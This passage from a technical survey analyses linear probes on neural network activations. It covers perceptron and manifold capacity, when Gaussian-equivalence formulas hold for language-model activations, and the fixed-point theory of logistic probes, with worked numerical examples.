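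$$\frac1p\,\mathbb E\log V=\alpha\,\mathbb E\log H\!\left(\frac{\kappa+\sqrt q\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)+\frac12\log(1-q)+\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where α = n/p is the sample ratio and q takes the value that minimises the right side.

With few examples, many different directions separate the data, and two of them chosen at random are nearly orthogonal. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) explains that their overlap q grows from near 0 at low load to 1 at the maximum load, beyond which no direction separates the data. Solving for q at zero margin with n = p, half the maximum load, gives about 0.59.

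The capacity follows from letting q approach 1. The first term is then close to −α E[(κ + z)₊²]/(2(1 − q)), where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and the last term is close to 1/(2(1 − q)). Separating directions exist as long as the last term is the larger of the two. The largest possible α therefore satisfies

$$\frac1\alpha=\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}(t+\kappa)^2\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt .$$

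At κ = 0 the integral is one half, so α = 2. The table gives α for other values of κ. A *support vector* is a point exactly at the required margin. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, notes that at zero margin half of the points are support vectors, and that this fraction grows with κ.

| Required margin κ | Capacity α | Largest n at p = 4,096 | Support vectors |
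|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8,192 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 3,937 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2,128 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 820 | 98% |

At zero margin the answer agrees with Cover's threshold for coin-flip labels. Cover's counting argument is exact for every n and p, and only requires the points to be in *general position*, meaning that any p of them are linearly independent. The probability that coin-flip labels are separable equals the probability that n − 1 fair coin flips produce at most p − 1 heads. For p = 4,096, this probability is 98% with 8,000 points, 50% with 8,192 and 1% with 8,400.

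A probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can therefore fit almost any labelling of 8,000 texts, so perfect separation of the training data is not, on its own, evidence that the probe has found a concept. Nor is a wide margin when n is small. With 500 randomly labelled points in 4,096 dimensions, Gardner's formula gives a maximum margin of 2.68. Every point is at least 2.68 units on its correct side, even though distances from a hyperplane chosen in advance have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's accuracy on new points is still 50%. About 498 of the 500 points are support vectors, so the fitted direction depends on nearly every example.

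### Where proofs confirm the answer and where symmetry fails

Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, proved the formula for V and the capacity for every sample ratio and every non-negative margin. Their proof relies on convexity. The conditions y_i w·x_i/√p ≥ κ define an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. The Brunn-Minkowski theorem, a classical result about slices of convex sets, limits how much a random point of such a set can vary in any direction. As a result, two random solutions almost always have the same overlap, so replica symmetry holds. Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, later gave simpler proofs of many of these results. For convex fits more generally, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem is a rigorous alternative to the replica method.

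*Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (Clark and Sompolinsky, 2024) derives the capacity another way, by adding one example to a data set that has already been fitted, as in the leave-one-out argument for ridge regression. Let t be the new example's score under the old direction. If t is below κ, the fit raises the score to exactly κ and the example becomes a support vector; otherwise nothing changes. Gardner's formula is equivalent to requiring that the squared corrections (κ − t)², summed over all examples that need one, equal p.

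Clark and Sompolinsky also show why a careful method is necessary. Treating the fitted coefficients as independent of the data gives the right capacity, but it also leads to a second, contradictory formula for the same quantity. This shortcut omits a factor of 1 − s/p, where s is the number of support vectors. The factor measures how strongly the weights respond to a small perturbation. It happens to cancel from the capacity, but it doesn't cancel from other quantities, such as the sizes of the individual coefficients.

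Replica symmetry can fail when the problem isn't convex. The good solutions may then form separate clusters, and the overlap between two copies can depend on whether they are in the same cluster. Shcherbina and Tirozzi give as examples the Hopfield model of memory and the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model of disordered magnets, where the symmetric answer is correct only at low load or high temperature. They also mention a close relative of Gardner's problem, studied by Gardner and Derrida. One version of it is to minimize the number of misclassified points when no perfect separation exists.

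Restricting each of the perceptron's weights to +1 or −1 makes proofs much harder. There are then only 2ᵖ candidate weight vectors, and each fits n random labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the capacity cannot exceed 1. The conjectured value is about 0.833. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) proves an upper bound of 0.847, using Shcherbina and Tirozzi's theorem about unrestricted weights.

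Researchers still use the replica method for models that proofs don't yet cover, including autoencoders. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, studied a network whose first layer takes one large training step before a ridge regression fits the second. They approximated the trained first layer as a random matrix plus a single learned direction, then derived the test error with the replica method, which they call "non-rigorous". The predictions closely matched simulated networks. The match supports the formula for the model they tested, but not the replica method in general.

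### From single points to classes

Gardner's points are unrelated. The activations for a class such as "nouns" or "dogs" form a cloud, which this literature calls a *manifold* even when it is only a finite set of points. Chung extended Gardner's calculation to such clouds. Suppose we give each of P classes in p dimensions a random label, shared by all its points. The *manifold capacity* is the ratio P/p at which half of these random labelings are linearly separable.

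*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives the range of the capacity. If every class is a single point, the capacity is 2, as before. If each class consists of M points with no common structure, the readout has to separate all PM points individually and the capacity is 2/M. The capacity for real classes should fall between these values.

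The argument with one added example carries over if we add a whole class. The direction now has to move until the worst-placed point of the new class is on the correct side. Cohen and colleagues call this an *anchor point*. It may also be a weighted average of several points. Which point it is depends on the labels and positions of the other classes, so each class has a whole distribution of anchor points. Three summaries of these distributions and of the class centres determine the capacity:

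- The *manifold radius* R is the spread of a class's anchor points relative to the size of its centre.
- The *manifold dimension* D is the effective number of directions in which they spread.
- The *centre correlation* is the average absolute cosine between the centres of different classes.

When D is large and the classes are placed independently of each other, the capacity is approximately

$$\alpha\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

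With D = 80 and R = 1.4, the capacity is 0.019, enough for about 77 classes in 4,096 dimensions. With D = 20 and R = 0.8, it is 0.128, enough for about 525. Correlated centres lower the capacity. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, explain that one can account for the correlations by projecting out the few directions the centres share.

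### Estimating capacity from activations

The direct way to measure capacity is by simulation. One projects the activations onto m random dimensions, draws random groupings of the classes and checks how many are separable. The capacity is P/m at the value of m where half of the groupings are separable. Searching for that value takes many classifier fits.

The theoretical estimate avoids the search. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that draws random labels for the classes and a random Gaussian vector t, then projects t onto the cone of all non-negative combinations of the activations, each multiplied by its label. The capacity is P/N*, where N* is the average squared length of the projection. Each projection is a quadratic program, and its solution also identifies the anchor points, from which R and D are calculated.

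N* is the number of random dimensions at which separation becomes possible. It equals the statistical dimension of this cone, which also gave the error of constrained regression. For widely spread single points, the cone resembles the set of vectors with P non-negative coordinates, whose statistical dimension is P/2, and this recovers the capacity of 2. Chou and colleagues report that the gap between the theoretical and simulated values shrinks like 1/p.

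### Tests on image and language networks

Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The main experiment, on AlexNet, used five selections of 50 classes, with the 10% of images that scored highest for each class. Manifold dimension fell from more than 80 in early layers to roughly 20 just before the output, and the radius shrank from over 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity, relative to its value for unstructured points, rose from about 1 at the pixels to about 10 in the last layers. Networks with random weights showed very little improvement, and when Cohen and colleagues shuffled images between classes, the geometry stayed the same from layer to layer.

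The theoretical capacity agreed well with the simulated capacity across layers, both for these classes and for sets of shifted or distorted copies of one image. This counts as a quantitative forecast because the theoretical value doesn't use the simulation's result, but both are computed from the same activations. The agreement therefore shows that the approximations hold for 50 real classes, but it doesn't test predictions about new images.

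In further experiments that changed the geometry directly, enlarging every class around its centre lowered capacity, and randomising the centres raised it, especially in the first layers. Replacing each class with a ball of the same radius and dimension barely changed the capacity, so radius and dimension are a good summary of the shape. The fall in dimension mattered more for capacity than the fall in radius. Balls with the measured dimension but the radius fixed at its pixel value had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones.

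Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, applied the analysis to BERT and four other language models of that period, mostly with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Their classes were 80 common words, 33 parts of speech, 61 semantic tags, several types of name and 22 depths in a sentence's grammatical tree. They used 50 examples per class and five repetitions. Theoretical and simulated capacity again matched.

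The change in capacity across layers depended on whether the input contained the word or a mask in its place. When the word was masked and the model had to predict it from context, capacity rose across layers for words, parts of speech, semantic tags and names, but not for tree depth. When the word was unmasked, capacity fell across layers, most steeply for the words themselves. The first layer separates unmasked words almost perfectly, and later layers mix in information from the context.

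### Memorisation and feature learning

The random labels in Gardner's problem are a mathematical device, but Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues trained real networks on random labels in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). In the main experiment, they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with half of the training labels randomly permuted. They measured capacity with 50 examples per class, so the value for unstructured classes was 2/50, or 0.04. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

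At the point of highest test accuracy, the network had not yet memorised the false labels, and images grouped by those labels had a capacity close to 0.04 in every layer. When the same images were grouped by their true labels, capacity rose with depth, even though the network had been trained to predict the false ones. By the end of training, the capacity of the groups with false labels had risen sharply in the last few layers but had hardly changed in the early ones.

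This suggested that reverting the late layers would undo the memorisation. Stephenson and colleagues reset the weights of only the last convolutional layer to their values from earlier in training, and the network recovered more than 90% of its best test accuracy. The geometry correctly predicted where to intervene, but not how much accuracy would return.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths with 10% of the labels permuted. Test accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks grew. Manifold dimension fell, rose and fell again, while radius and centre correlation changed steadily. They leave the cause of this pattern open.

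Chou and colleagues asked whether capacity can measure how much a network changes its features during training. A network can reach good accuracy in a *lazy* way, with almost no change to its features, or in a *rich* way that reshapes them. A scale factor on the network's output controls which happens. Richer training produced higher capacity in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and in two-layer networks trained on artificial data. In the two-layer networks, capacity distinguished the settings better than the change in the weights did.

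Chou and colleagues also prove a version of this for a two-layer network after one gradient step, in the proportional limit. When the training labels depend on one hidden direction, capacity increases with the learning rate, and test accuracy increases with capacity. The relation between capacity and accuracy depends on the ratios between the number of examples, the number of hidden units and the input dimension, so the theorem gives no single conversion from one to the other. It covers only the first step because the Gaussian approximation it relies on may fail in later steps.

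They also fitted linear probes for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy improved as training became richer, up to a scale factor of about 0.1, but dropped sharply at about 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not show this drop. The capacity of the CIFAR-100 classes closely followed probe accuracy, so it captured the trend correctly. The geometric explanation is weaker, because they gave it after seeing the drop and it differed between networks. In VGG-11 the radius grew and the centres became more aligned with the directions in which the classes vary, while in ResNet-18 the dimension grew.

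### Random groupings and one chosen concept

Manifold capacity predicts whether a linear readout can separate random groupings of many classes. A probe usually has to separate one fixed grouping, such as true statements from false ones, and its user wants to know how accurate it will be on new inputs. Li and colleagues write that capacity "does not directly provide information about generalization", though they consider the related maximum margin a good proxy for test accuracy.

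Across similar models, capacity is often correlated with accuracy. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, compared four image classifiers on normal images and on images altered to fool them, using 50 classes of 50 images each. Capacity just before the output layer rose and fell with accuracy across networks and attack strengths. This is unsurprising, because capacity reflects how separable the classes are on average, and the classifiers' task was to tell the same kinds of classes apart.

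For parts of speech in BERT, with the word visible, capacity fell with depth. Probe accuracy also fell when probes were trained on 10% of the data, but it rose when they were trained on 80%. The ranking of layers by probe accuracy can therefore reverse as the sample ratio changes, whereas capacity gives one ranking for all sample sizes. Mamou and colleagues explain that the classes as a whole become more mixed in later layers, but the different uses of any one word move apart, and a probe with enough data can exploit this. For words that occur as at least three parts of speech, capacity rose with depth.

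In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) adapted the measure to a single concept by replacing random groupings with the true one. They had Ministral 3 8B, a reasoning model, work step by step through 256 logical expressions with 31 operations each. At each stage they grouped the activations by the result of a particular operation, true or false, and computed capacity as 2/N*. For 256 unstructured points, N* would be 128, giving a capacity of about 0.016.

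In layer 20, the capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote its result, fell back to near the random baseline, and rose again, less strongly, when a later operation needed the result. The second rise happened even when the prompt prevented the model from writing out the earlier values. Chun and colleagues found the same pattern when the model judged applicants against written criteria, and in two other models on the logic task. One of these, gpt-oss-20b, solved only 66% of the expressions without error.

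Probe accuracy, by contrast, stayed above 90% while the model computed the next two operations. Chun and colleagues conclude that the result remains stored but is no longer ready for use. The data fit this interpretation but don't establish it. N* measures how well the separation survives a random projection, which mixes all directions, so a concept that lies along a low-variance direction scores worse, even though a probe can still find that direction and read it accurately. The drop in capacity may therefore mean only that the result has moved to a lower-variance direction, where later layers may or may not still be able to use it. N* also uses no held-out examples, so it doesn't estimate accuracy on new inputs.

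A different formula does predict accuracy for one chosen pair of classes. Li and colleagues analyse a classifier that averages m examples of each class and assigns a new input to the nearer average. Its error is H(SNR), where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR depends on the distance between the class centres, the sizes and dimensions of the two clouds, and how much the line between the centres overlaps with the directions in which the classes vary. The accuracy formula for a difference of class means has the same structure. On ResNet-50 activations for 1,000 object categories absent from its training data, the predicted errors matched the measured ones for one, two and five examples per class. But the formula uses the true centres and spreads, and estimating those takes more than the m examples per class the classifier sees.

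Dimension has opposite effects in the two theories. If the line between the centres does not overlap with the directions of variation, SNR grows like √(Dm), because noise spread over more directions interferes less with the score. Quadrupling D at a fixed radius then doubles the SNR, for example from 1.5 to 3, which cuts the error from 6.7% to 0.1%. The same change cuts manifold capacity to a quarter.

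## When Gaussian formulas hold for real activations

Most of the exact formulas so far assume Gaussian activations, but a language model's activations are not Gaussian. *Gaussian equivalence* is the claim that an estimator often performs on real data as it would on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances. Whether this holds depends largely on the few directions that carry information about the label.

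### Why the shape of the distribution can drop out

A linear probe uses an activation h only through the score w·h, a sum of thousands of terms, one per coordinate. If the terms are only weakly dependent and none dominates, the score is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Its mean and variance then nearly determine its distribution, and for a given w they depend only on the mean and covariance of the activations.

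For example, suppose 4,096 independent coordinates are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. *Excess kurtosis*, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for each coordinate. The score along a random direction has an excess kurtosis of about −0.0015, so it is almost exactly Gaussian. But if a unit-length w has a weight of 0.8 on one coordinate and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the excess kurtosis is −0.82 and the histogram of scores has two humps.

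The formal condition rules out such directions. Let g be a Gaussian vector with the same mean and covariance as h, and let B be a set of weight vectors that contains the fitted one. The *one-directional central limit condition* requires that

$$\sup_{w\in B}\left|\,\mathbb E f(w\cdot h)-\mathbb E f(w\cdot g)\,\right|\to 0$$

for every bounded function f without jumps or arbitrarily steep slopes.

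A single Gaussian usually approximates data with several classes poorly. Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, therefore require the condition within each class. Under this assumption and some technical ones, they prove that training and test errors approach those on a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances. They tested this on pictures of clothing produced by a generative network and passed through a random nonlinear layer. Logistic and ridge classifiers had nearly the same errors on these features as on a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per type of clothing. This was a favourable case, because they also show that the outputs of such networks behave like Gaussian mixtures under some conditions on the weights.

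Neither version of the condition can be checked from the data alone, because both concern the fitted direction, which depends on the labels, the loss, the penalty and the sample. Histograms of single coordinates or random projections show the distribution along other directions, so they can miss departures from Gaussianity along the fitted one. Training favours directions that separate the classes, and these may be the least Gaussian.

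### Factors that carry the label

Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, replace this condition with one about the data. In their *linear factor mixture model*, an activation with label y = ±1 is

$$h=\sum_{k=1}^{p}(y\,s_k+e_k)\,v_k,$$

where the vₖ are fixed, linearly independent directions and the eₖ are independent noises with variance 1 and symmetric distributions. A small number q of *informative factors* have a signal sₖ > 0. The others have sₖ = 0 and contain only noise. If every eₖ is Gaussian, this is the usual two-class Gaussian mixture.

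For a probe with a smooth convex loss and a ridge penalty, they prove that the score of a new example has the same limiting distribution as

$$r=y\,m+\sigma\tilde e+\sum_{k=1}^{q}\psi_k e_k .$$

Here ẽ is standard normal, and the constants m, σ and ψ₁, …, ψ_q come from fixed-point equations in q + 3 unknowns. The thousands of noise factors merge into the Gaussian term σẽ, whatever their distributions, but the informative factors stay separate because the probe gives each a substantial weight. Accuracy on new data from the same distribution therefore matches the Gaussian formula exactly when the informative factors are Gaussian within each class.

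Suppose the only informative factor has signal 1.5 and noise of +1 or −1. The factor equals 0.5 or 2.5 in the positive class and −0.5 or −2.5 in the negative class, so its sign always gives the right label. The equivalent Gaussian model has class means of ±1.5 and standard deviation 1, so its lowest possible error is Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%.

A probe trained on limited data also picks up noise from the other factors, which hides much of the difference. For p = 4,096, orthogonal directions of length 1, and a probe that uses the difference of class means, the score is proportional to 1.5y + e + τẽ, where τ = √(p/n)/1.5. This gives the following errors.

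| Labelled examples | τ | Actual error | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,820 | 1 | 15.7% | 14.4% |
| 7,280 | 0.5 | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| 29,100 | 0.25 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| unlimited | 0 | 0% | 6.7% |

With fewer than two examples per dimension, the Gaussian formula predicts the error to within about a percentage point, even though the informative factor is as far from Gaussian as it could be. With seven examples per dimension, it overstates the error more than sixfold. Checking the formula on a small number of examples therefore does not justify using it for a large number.

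Mai and Liao also compared classifiers trained on 512 real clothing images with classifiers trained on Gaussian data that had the same class means and covariances. They treated the leading principal components as the informative factors. For coats and sandals, these components had strongly skewed distributions, and accuracy differed clearly between the images and the Gaussian data. For dresses and sneakers, the components were roughly Gaussian and the accuracies were much closer. Their condition correctly predicted which pair would follow the Gaussian formula. But the leading principal components need not be informative about the label, as with the birth-year data from Llama-2-7B.

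### What square loss ignores

With square loss, the fixed-point equations depend on the eₖ only through their means and variances. Training on real data or on its Gaussian equivalent therefore gives classifiers that are equally accurate on the same test set. Mai and Liao prove that when the informative factors are not Gaussian, only square loss and its trivial variants have this property.

The Gaussian formula can still give the wrong accuracy, because accuracy depends on the whole distribution of r. It gives the correct mean squared error for the score, because that error depends only on the score's mean and variance within each class. In the one-factor example with unlimited data, two-point and Gaussian noise give the same squared error, but the misclassification rate is 0% with two-point noise and 6.7% with Gaussian noise. The success of generalized cross-validation on network features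 was measured in squared error, so it is not evidence that those features are Gaussian.

Square loss uses only the means and covariances of the data. On a Gaussian mixture this loses no useful information, and earlier work proved that square loss is the best choice there. On other mixtures it can lose information. Suppose the example also has a second informative factor, with signal 0.5 and Gaussian noise. With unlimited data, square loss weights the two factors 3 to 1, in proportion to their signals, and has an error of 1.1%. The same weights are optimal on the equivalent Gaussian data, where the error is 5.7%. On the original data it would be better to ignore the second factor, because the first alone separates the classes perfectly. Logistic loss with a vanishing penalty finds this solution, since the loss can approach zero only if the classes are perfectly separated.

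Mai and Liao simulated a similar case with 800 examples in 200 dimensions. Logistic loss was more accurate than square loss, each at its best λ, but not on the equivalent Gaussian data. Square loss was also less accurate than the other losses on the coat and sandal images, while the losses differed little on dresses and sneakers. Mai and Liao leave open which loss is best when the informative factors are not Gaussian.

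### The general characterisation

Yaakoubi and colleagues extend the analysis to general convex losses and smooth convex penalties, without assuming that the data consist of independent factors. They find that the score of a new activation behaves like

$$h\cdot\mu_*+\alpha_* z,$$

where μ\* is the average of the fitted weight vector over training sets, α\* measures its random variation and z is standard normal. The score is therefore Gaussian if and only if h·μ\* is. This makes precise why random projections are a poor test, since only the projection onto μ\* matters. The result depends on their conjectured version of the convex Gaussian min-max theorem and on the assumption that the fitted weights are themselves approximately Gaussian.

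They distinguish the claim that the score is Gaussian from the claim that the error equals the error on Gaussian data. In regression with a linear target and square loss, the errors can be equal even when the score is not Gaussian. To show this, they simulated inputs with bimodal entries, with p = 30 and n = 50, and varied the loss gradually from squared to absolute error. The Gaussian prediction was accurate for squared error and failed once the loss included absolute error. On handwritten digits, with 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other, the scores were visibly non-Gaussian and the Gaussian prediction of the error was wrong, but their corrected formula followed the measurements.

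The breakdown also affects the direction of the fitted probe. On a two-class Gaussian mixture with a ridge penalty, the average fitted vector is proportional to (λI + νΣ)⁻¹μ, where ν is a positive number that depends on the loss. Changing the loss on Gaussian data therefore moves the average probe only within this family of directions, which Sadeghi and Becker used for probing and steering. Non-Gaussian informative factors add terms along their own directions vₖ unless the loss is square. A logistic probe can then point in a direction that no choice of λ in the family gives.

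### A different scale for every example

Gaussian equivalence also fails if each activation has its own random overall scale. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) studies the mixture h = yμ + √Δ z, where z is a standard Gaussian vector and Δ is a random number drawn once per example. If Δ is occasionally very large, the data have heavy tails. All coordinates of an example share the same Δ, so summing over more coordinates does not average it out.

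For example, let Δ be 0.5 for 90% of examples and 5.5 for the rest, so its average is 1. With ‖μ‖ = 1.5, a classifier using the true direction misclassifies 4.1% of examples, versus 6.7% for Gaussian data with the same covariance. The error is lower because most points are closer to their class mean than the covariance suggests, while a few distant points raise the average variance. Adomaityte and colleagues found the same effect in fitted classifiers with 1,000 dimensions, where their formulas agreed closely with simulations. When they mixed in data with infinite variance, errors rose instead.

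A random scale also changes the best penalty λ. For two equally large Gaussian classes with equal noise variances, the best λ is infinite, which gives the difference of class means. For heavy-tailed classes, the best λ is finite and depends on n/p. The difference of means weights all examples equally, but a square-loss fit with finite λ multiplies the weight of an example with scale Δ by 1/(1 + vΔ), for some constant v, so the noisiest examples have less influence.

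The ridge formulas fail when examples have random scales. Their derivation assumes that t, which measures how far one example pulls the fit towards itself, is nearly the same for every example, but with random scales t is proportional to Δ. Generalized cross-validation then becomes unreliable because it corrects all training errors by one common factor. Ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this problem by computing a separate factor for each example. *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (2016) notes that the distribution of the scales also changes the limiting estimation error in robust regression.

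Shuffling the labels would not reveal the failure. Adomaityte and colleagues show that an unpenalized square-loss fit to random labels has training error 1 − p/n for n > p, whatever the distribution of Δ.

A more useful check is whether the activations have similar lengths. *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (2010) recommends plotting a histogram of ‖h‖²/p and warns that random matrix results are unlikely to help if the values do not cluster around one number. *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices* (2009) adds that the standard models make different data vectors almost orthogonal. According to *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (2011), these two geometric properties affect the results far more than the exact distribution of the entries does.

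For 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variances, the squared length varies by about 2% from one example to the next. But if one principal component holds half of the total variance, the squared length varies by about 70%, even for Gaussian data. So it makes sense to remove the few dominant components of language model activations before plotting the histogram.

### What language-model activations look like

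The clearest departure from Gaussian data is a few extremely large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in fixed coordinates and on particular tokens. In Llama-2-7B, they occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, on the first token and on a full stop or newline. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such outliers, one or two principal components explain 50 to 90% of the variance in the affected layers, whereas other models need hundreds.

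*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds these values only in intermediate layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single input channel of one feed-forward layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports them in newer architectures too.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes these values as nearly constant across inputs. Replacing them with their average barely harms the model, but setting them to zero severely degrades it. A massive activation therefore behaves more like a flag for certain tokens than like heavy-tailed noise. If a coordinate is 1,000 on 1% of tokens and near zero on the rest, its standard deviation is about 100, but it never takes values near 100.

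The effect on a probe probably depends on which tokens the researcher collects. If all activations come from tokens of one type, the flag is constant and subtracting the mean removes it. If only some texts end in a full stop, the flag varies. If full stops are also more common in one class, the flag becomes an informative factor with a two-point distribution.

Apart from the outliers, histograms of activations often look Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports this for the inputs to the feed-forward layers of several models, and cites earlier work that found more sharply peaked distributions inside those layers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measures outliers by the kurtosis across the coordinates of one activation. Neither the histograms nor the kurtosis tests Gaussian equivalence, which concerns the distribution of one fitted score across many inputs.

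Residual connections also give a theoretical reason not to expect perfect averaging. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), each layer of a network without residual connections mixes the activation's coordinates again, which keeps them close to Gaussian. Standard transformers add each layer's output to the previous activation, so departures from Gaussian carry forward and may accumulate.

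### Tokens from the same text

The formulas also assume independent examples, but activations within a text are correlated. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the span of the previous 500 tokens' activations explains up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. In 4,096 dimensions, 500 unrelated directions would explain only about 12%. The correlations also change with position in the text, and later activations vary along more directions than earlier ones.

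Such correlations can make a dataset's effective size much smaller than its number of activations. Suppose we compute a difference of class means from 100 texts with 50 tokens each, and the noise in any two tokens of a text has a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 25.5 times what it would be for independent tokens, so the 5,000 activations are equivalent to about 196 independent ones. With p = 4,096, ‖μ‖ = 2 and noise of variance 1, the overlap formula gives 0.91 for 5,000 independent examples and 0.40 for 196.

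Atanasov and colleagues' exact theory handles correlated examples, but it assumes that every direction in activation space has the same pattern of correlation over time. Language models seem to violate this assumption. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that signals along the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary persist after the tokens that activate them, and models each direction's signal with its own timescale. A slowly changing topic would then have a smaller effective sample size than a grammatical property that changes with every word, even in the same dataset.

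### Concepts that are mostly absent

Many concepts are relevant to only a few texts. If a concept is absent from most activations and strongly active in the rest, its factor is far from Gaussian. The effect on probes is an inference from the results above, because Mai and Liao tested simulated factors and images, and their theorem does not strictly cover this case. The theorem assumes that the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution in both classes. It also assumes that the directions are linearly independent, which is impossible if a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

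Sparse concepts unrelated to the label should mostly be harmless, because many of them average out in the score, but very rare ones are an exception. Suppose that p independent concepts of equal variance are each active in a fraction π of texts, at a fixed strength. When π is small, the score along a random direction has an excess kurtosis of about 3/(pπ). With p = 4,096, this is 0.7 for concepts active in one text in 1,000 and 7 for those active in one in 10,000. In the second case, even a random projection is far from Gaussian.

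The Gaussian formula may still work if the label records whether the concept is active. Equivalence only requires factors to be Gaussian within each class. Across all texts the factor has two values, but within each class it may be constant apart from background noise. A concept whose strength varies a lot when active would be a harder case.

The formula is least reliable when the concept is active in only part of one class. Suppose a probe for toxic text relies on insults, which add 5 to the score in 20% of toxic texts and never occur in non-toxic texts, while everything else adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With equally many texts in each class, the best threshold gives 60% accuracy, because the probe misses the 80% of toxic texts without insults. Gaussian classes with the same means and variances would allow 74%. The Gaussian formula therefore overestimates accuracy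 here, whereas it underestimated accuracy in the earlier two-point example with plenty of data, so no fixed correction would repair it. A histogram of the probe's scores on held-out toxic texts would show the problem as a large group near 0 and a small one near 5.

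## Logistic probes on language models

Two recent papers allow the exact theory of logistic probes to be compared with measurements on language models. RAPTOR, by Gao and colleagues, states the equations for a ridge-penalised logistic probe and checks the trend they predict as the number of labels grows. A later paper from Anthropic and the University of Washington fits empirical laws to probes on models of very different widths. The theory looks adequate in RAPTOR's check, but the later paper shows that it gets the effect of width wrong unless something else changes as models grow.

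### The fixed-point equations

Gao and colleagues assume activations whose p coordinates are independent and standard normal, after rescaling. The label of an activation h is +1 with probability S(β·h), where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is the true direction. Here κ is the length of β, so a larger κ means less random labels. The probe minimises the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². When n and p grow with n/p = δ, three numbers describe the fit:

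- α is the component of the fitted weights w along β.
- σ is the length of the part of w perpendicular to β, which is pure estimation error.
- γ measures how strongly the fit responds to a single training example.

These numbers solve

$$1=\frac{2\delta}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[S(-\kappa Z_1)\,(V-\eta(V))^2\big],$$

$$\frac{\alpha}{\delta}=-2\kappa\,\mathbb E\big[S'(-\kappa Z_1)\,\eta(V)\big],$$

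$$1-\frac1\delta+\gamma\lambda=\mathbb E\left[\frac{2\,S(-\kappa Z_1)}{1+\gamma S'(\eta(V))}\right].$$

Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables, V = αZ₁ + σZ₂, and η(V) is the solution of η + γS(η) = V.

The number −V is the score of a new example multiplied by its label, so it is negative when the probe misclassifies the example. Adding the example to the training set raises this product to −η(V). The increase, V − η(V), is close to γ for a badly misclassified example and close to zero for one that the probe already classifies correctly with confidence. The factor 2S(−κZ₁) accounts for labels usually agreeing with the true score.

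The first equation sets σ² equal to δ times the average squared pull. Each pull adds the example's activation, multiplied by the pull divided by p, to the weights. An activation has a squared length of about p, so n such moves in unrelated directions have a total squared length of n/p times the average squared pull. The second equation sums the components of these moves along β, where they reinforce each other. The third determines γ and corresponds to the equation for the effective penalty in ridge regression. In ridge regression, the same factor shrinks the error on every training example, whereas here the pull depends on how well the probe already does on that example.

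The system is a special case of the one in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, which has six unknowns because it allows penalties other than ridge. One can solve it by the same repeated substitution used for the M-estimator equations. The theorem assumes the solution is unique. *Observable adjustments in single-index models for regularized M-estimators* (2022) adds that, without a penalty, the corresponding three equations have a solution exactly when a finite fit exists.

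### Accuracy, overlap and the choice of penalty

Once α and σ are known, the overlap with β is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}},$$

and the accuracy on new examples is

$$\mathbb E\left[S(\kappa Z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha Z}{\sigma}\right)+S(-\kappa Z)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\alpha Z}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where Z is standard normal. For a given κ, both depend on the fit only through the ratio α/σ. In this model, then, the penalty that gives the best accuracy also gives the best direction. This depends on the equal variances.

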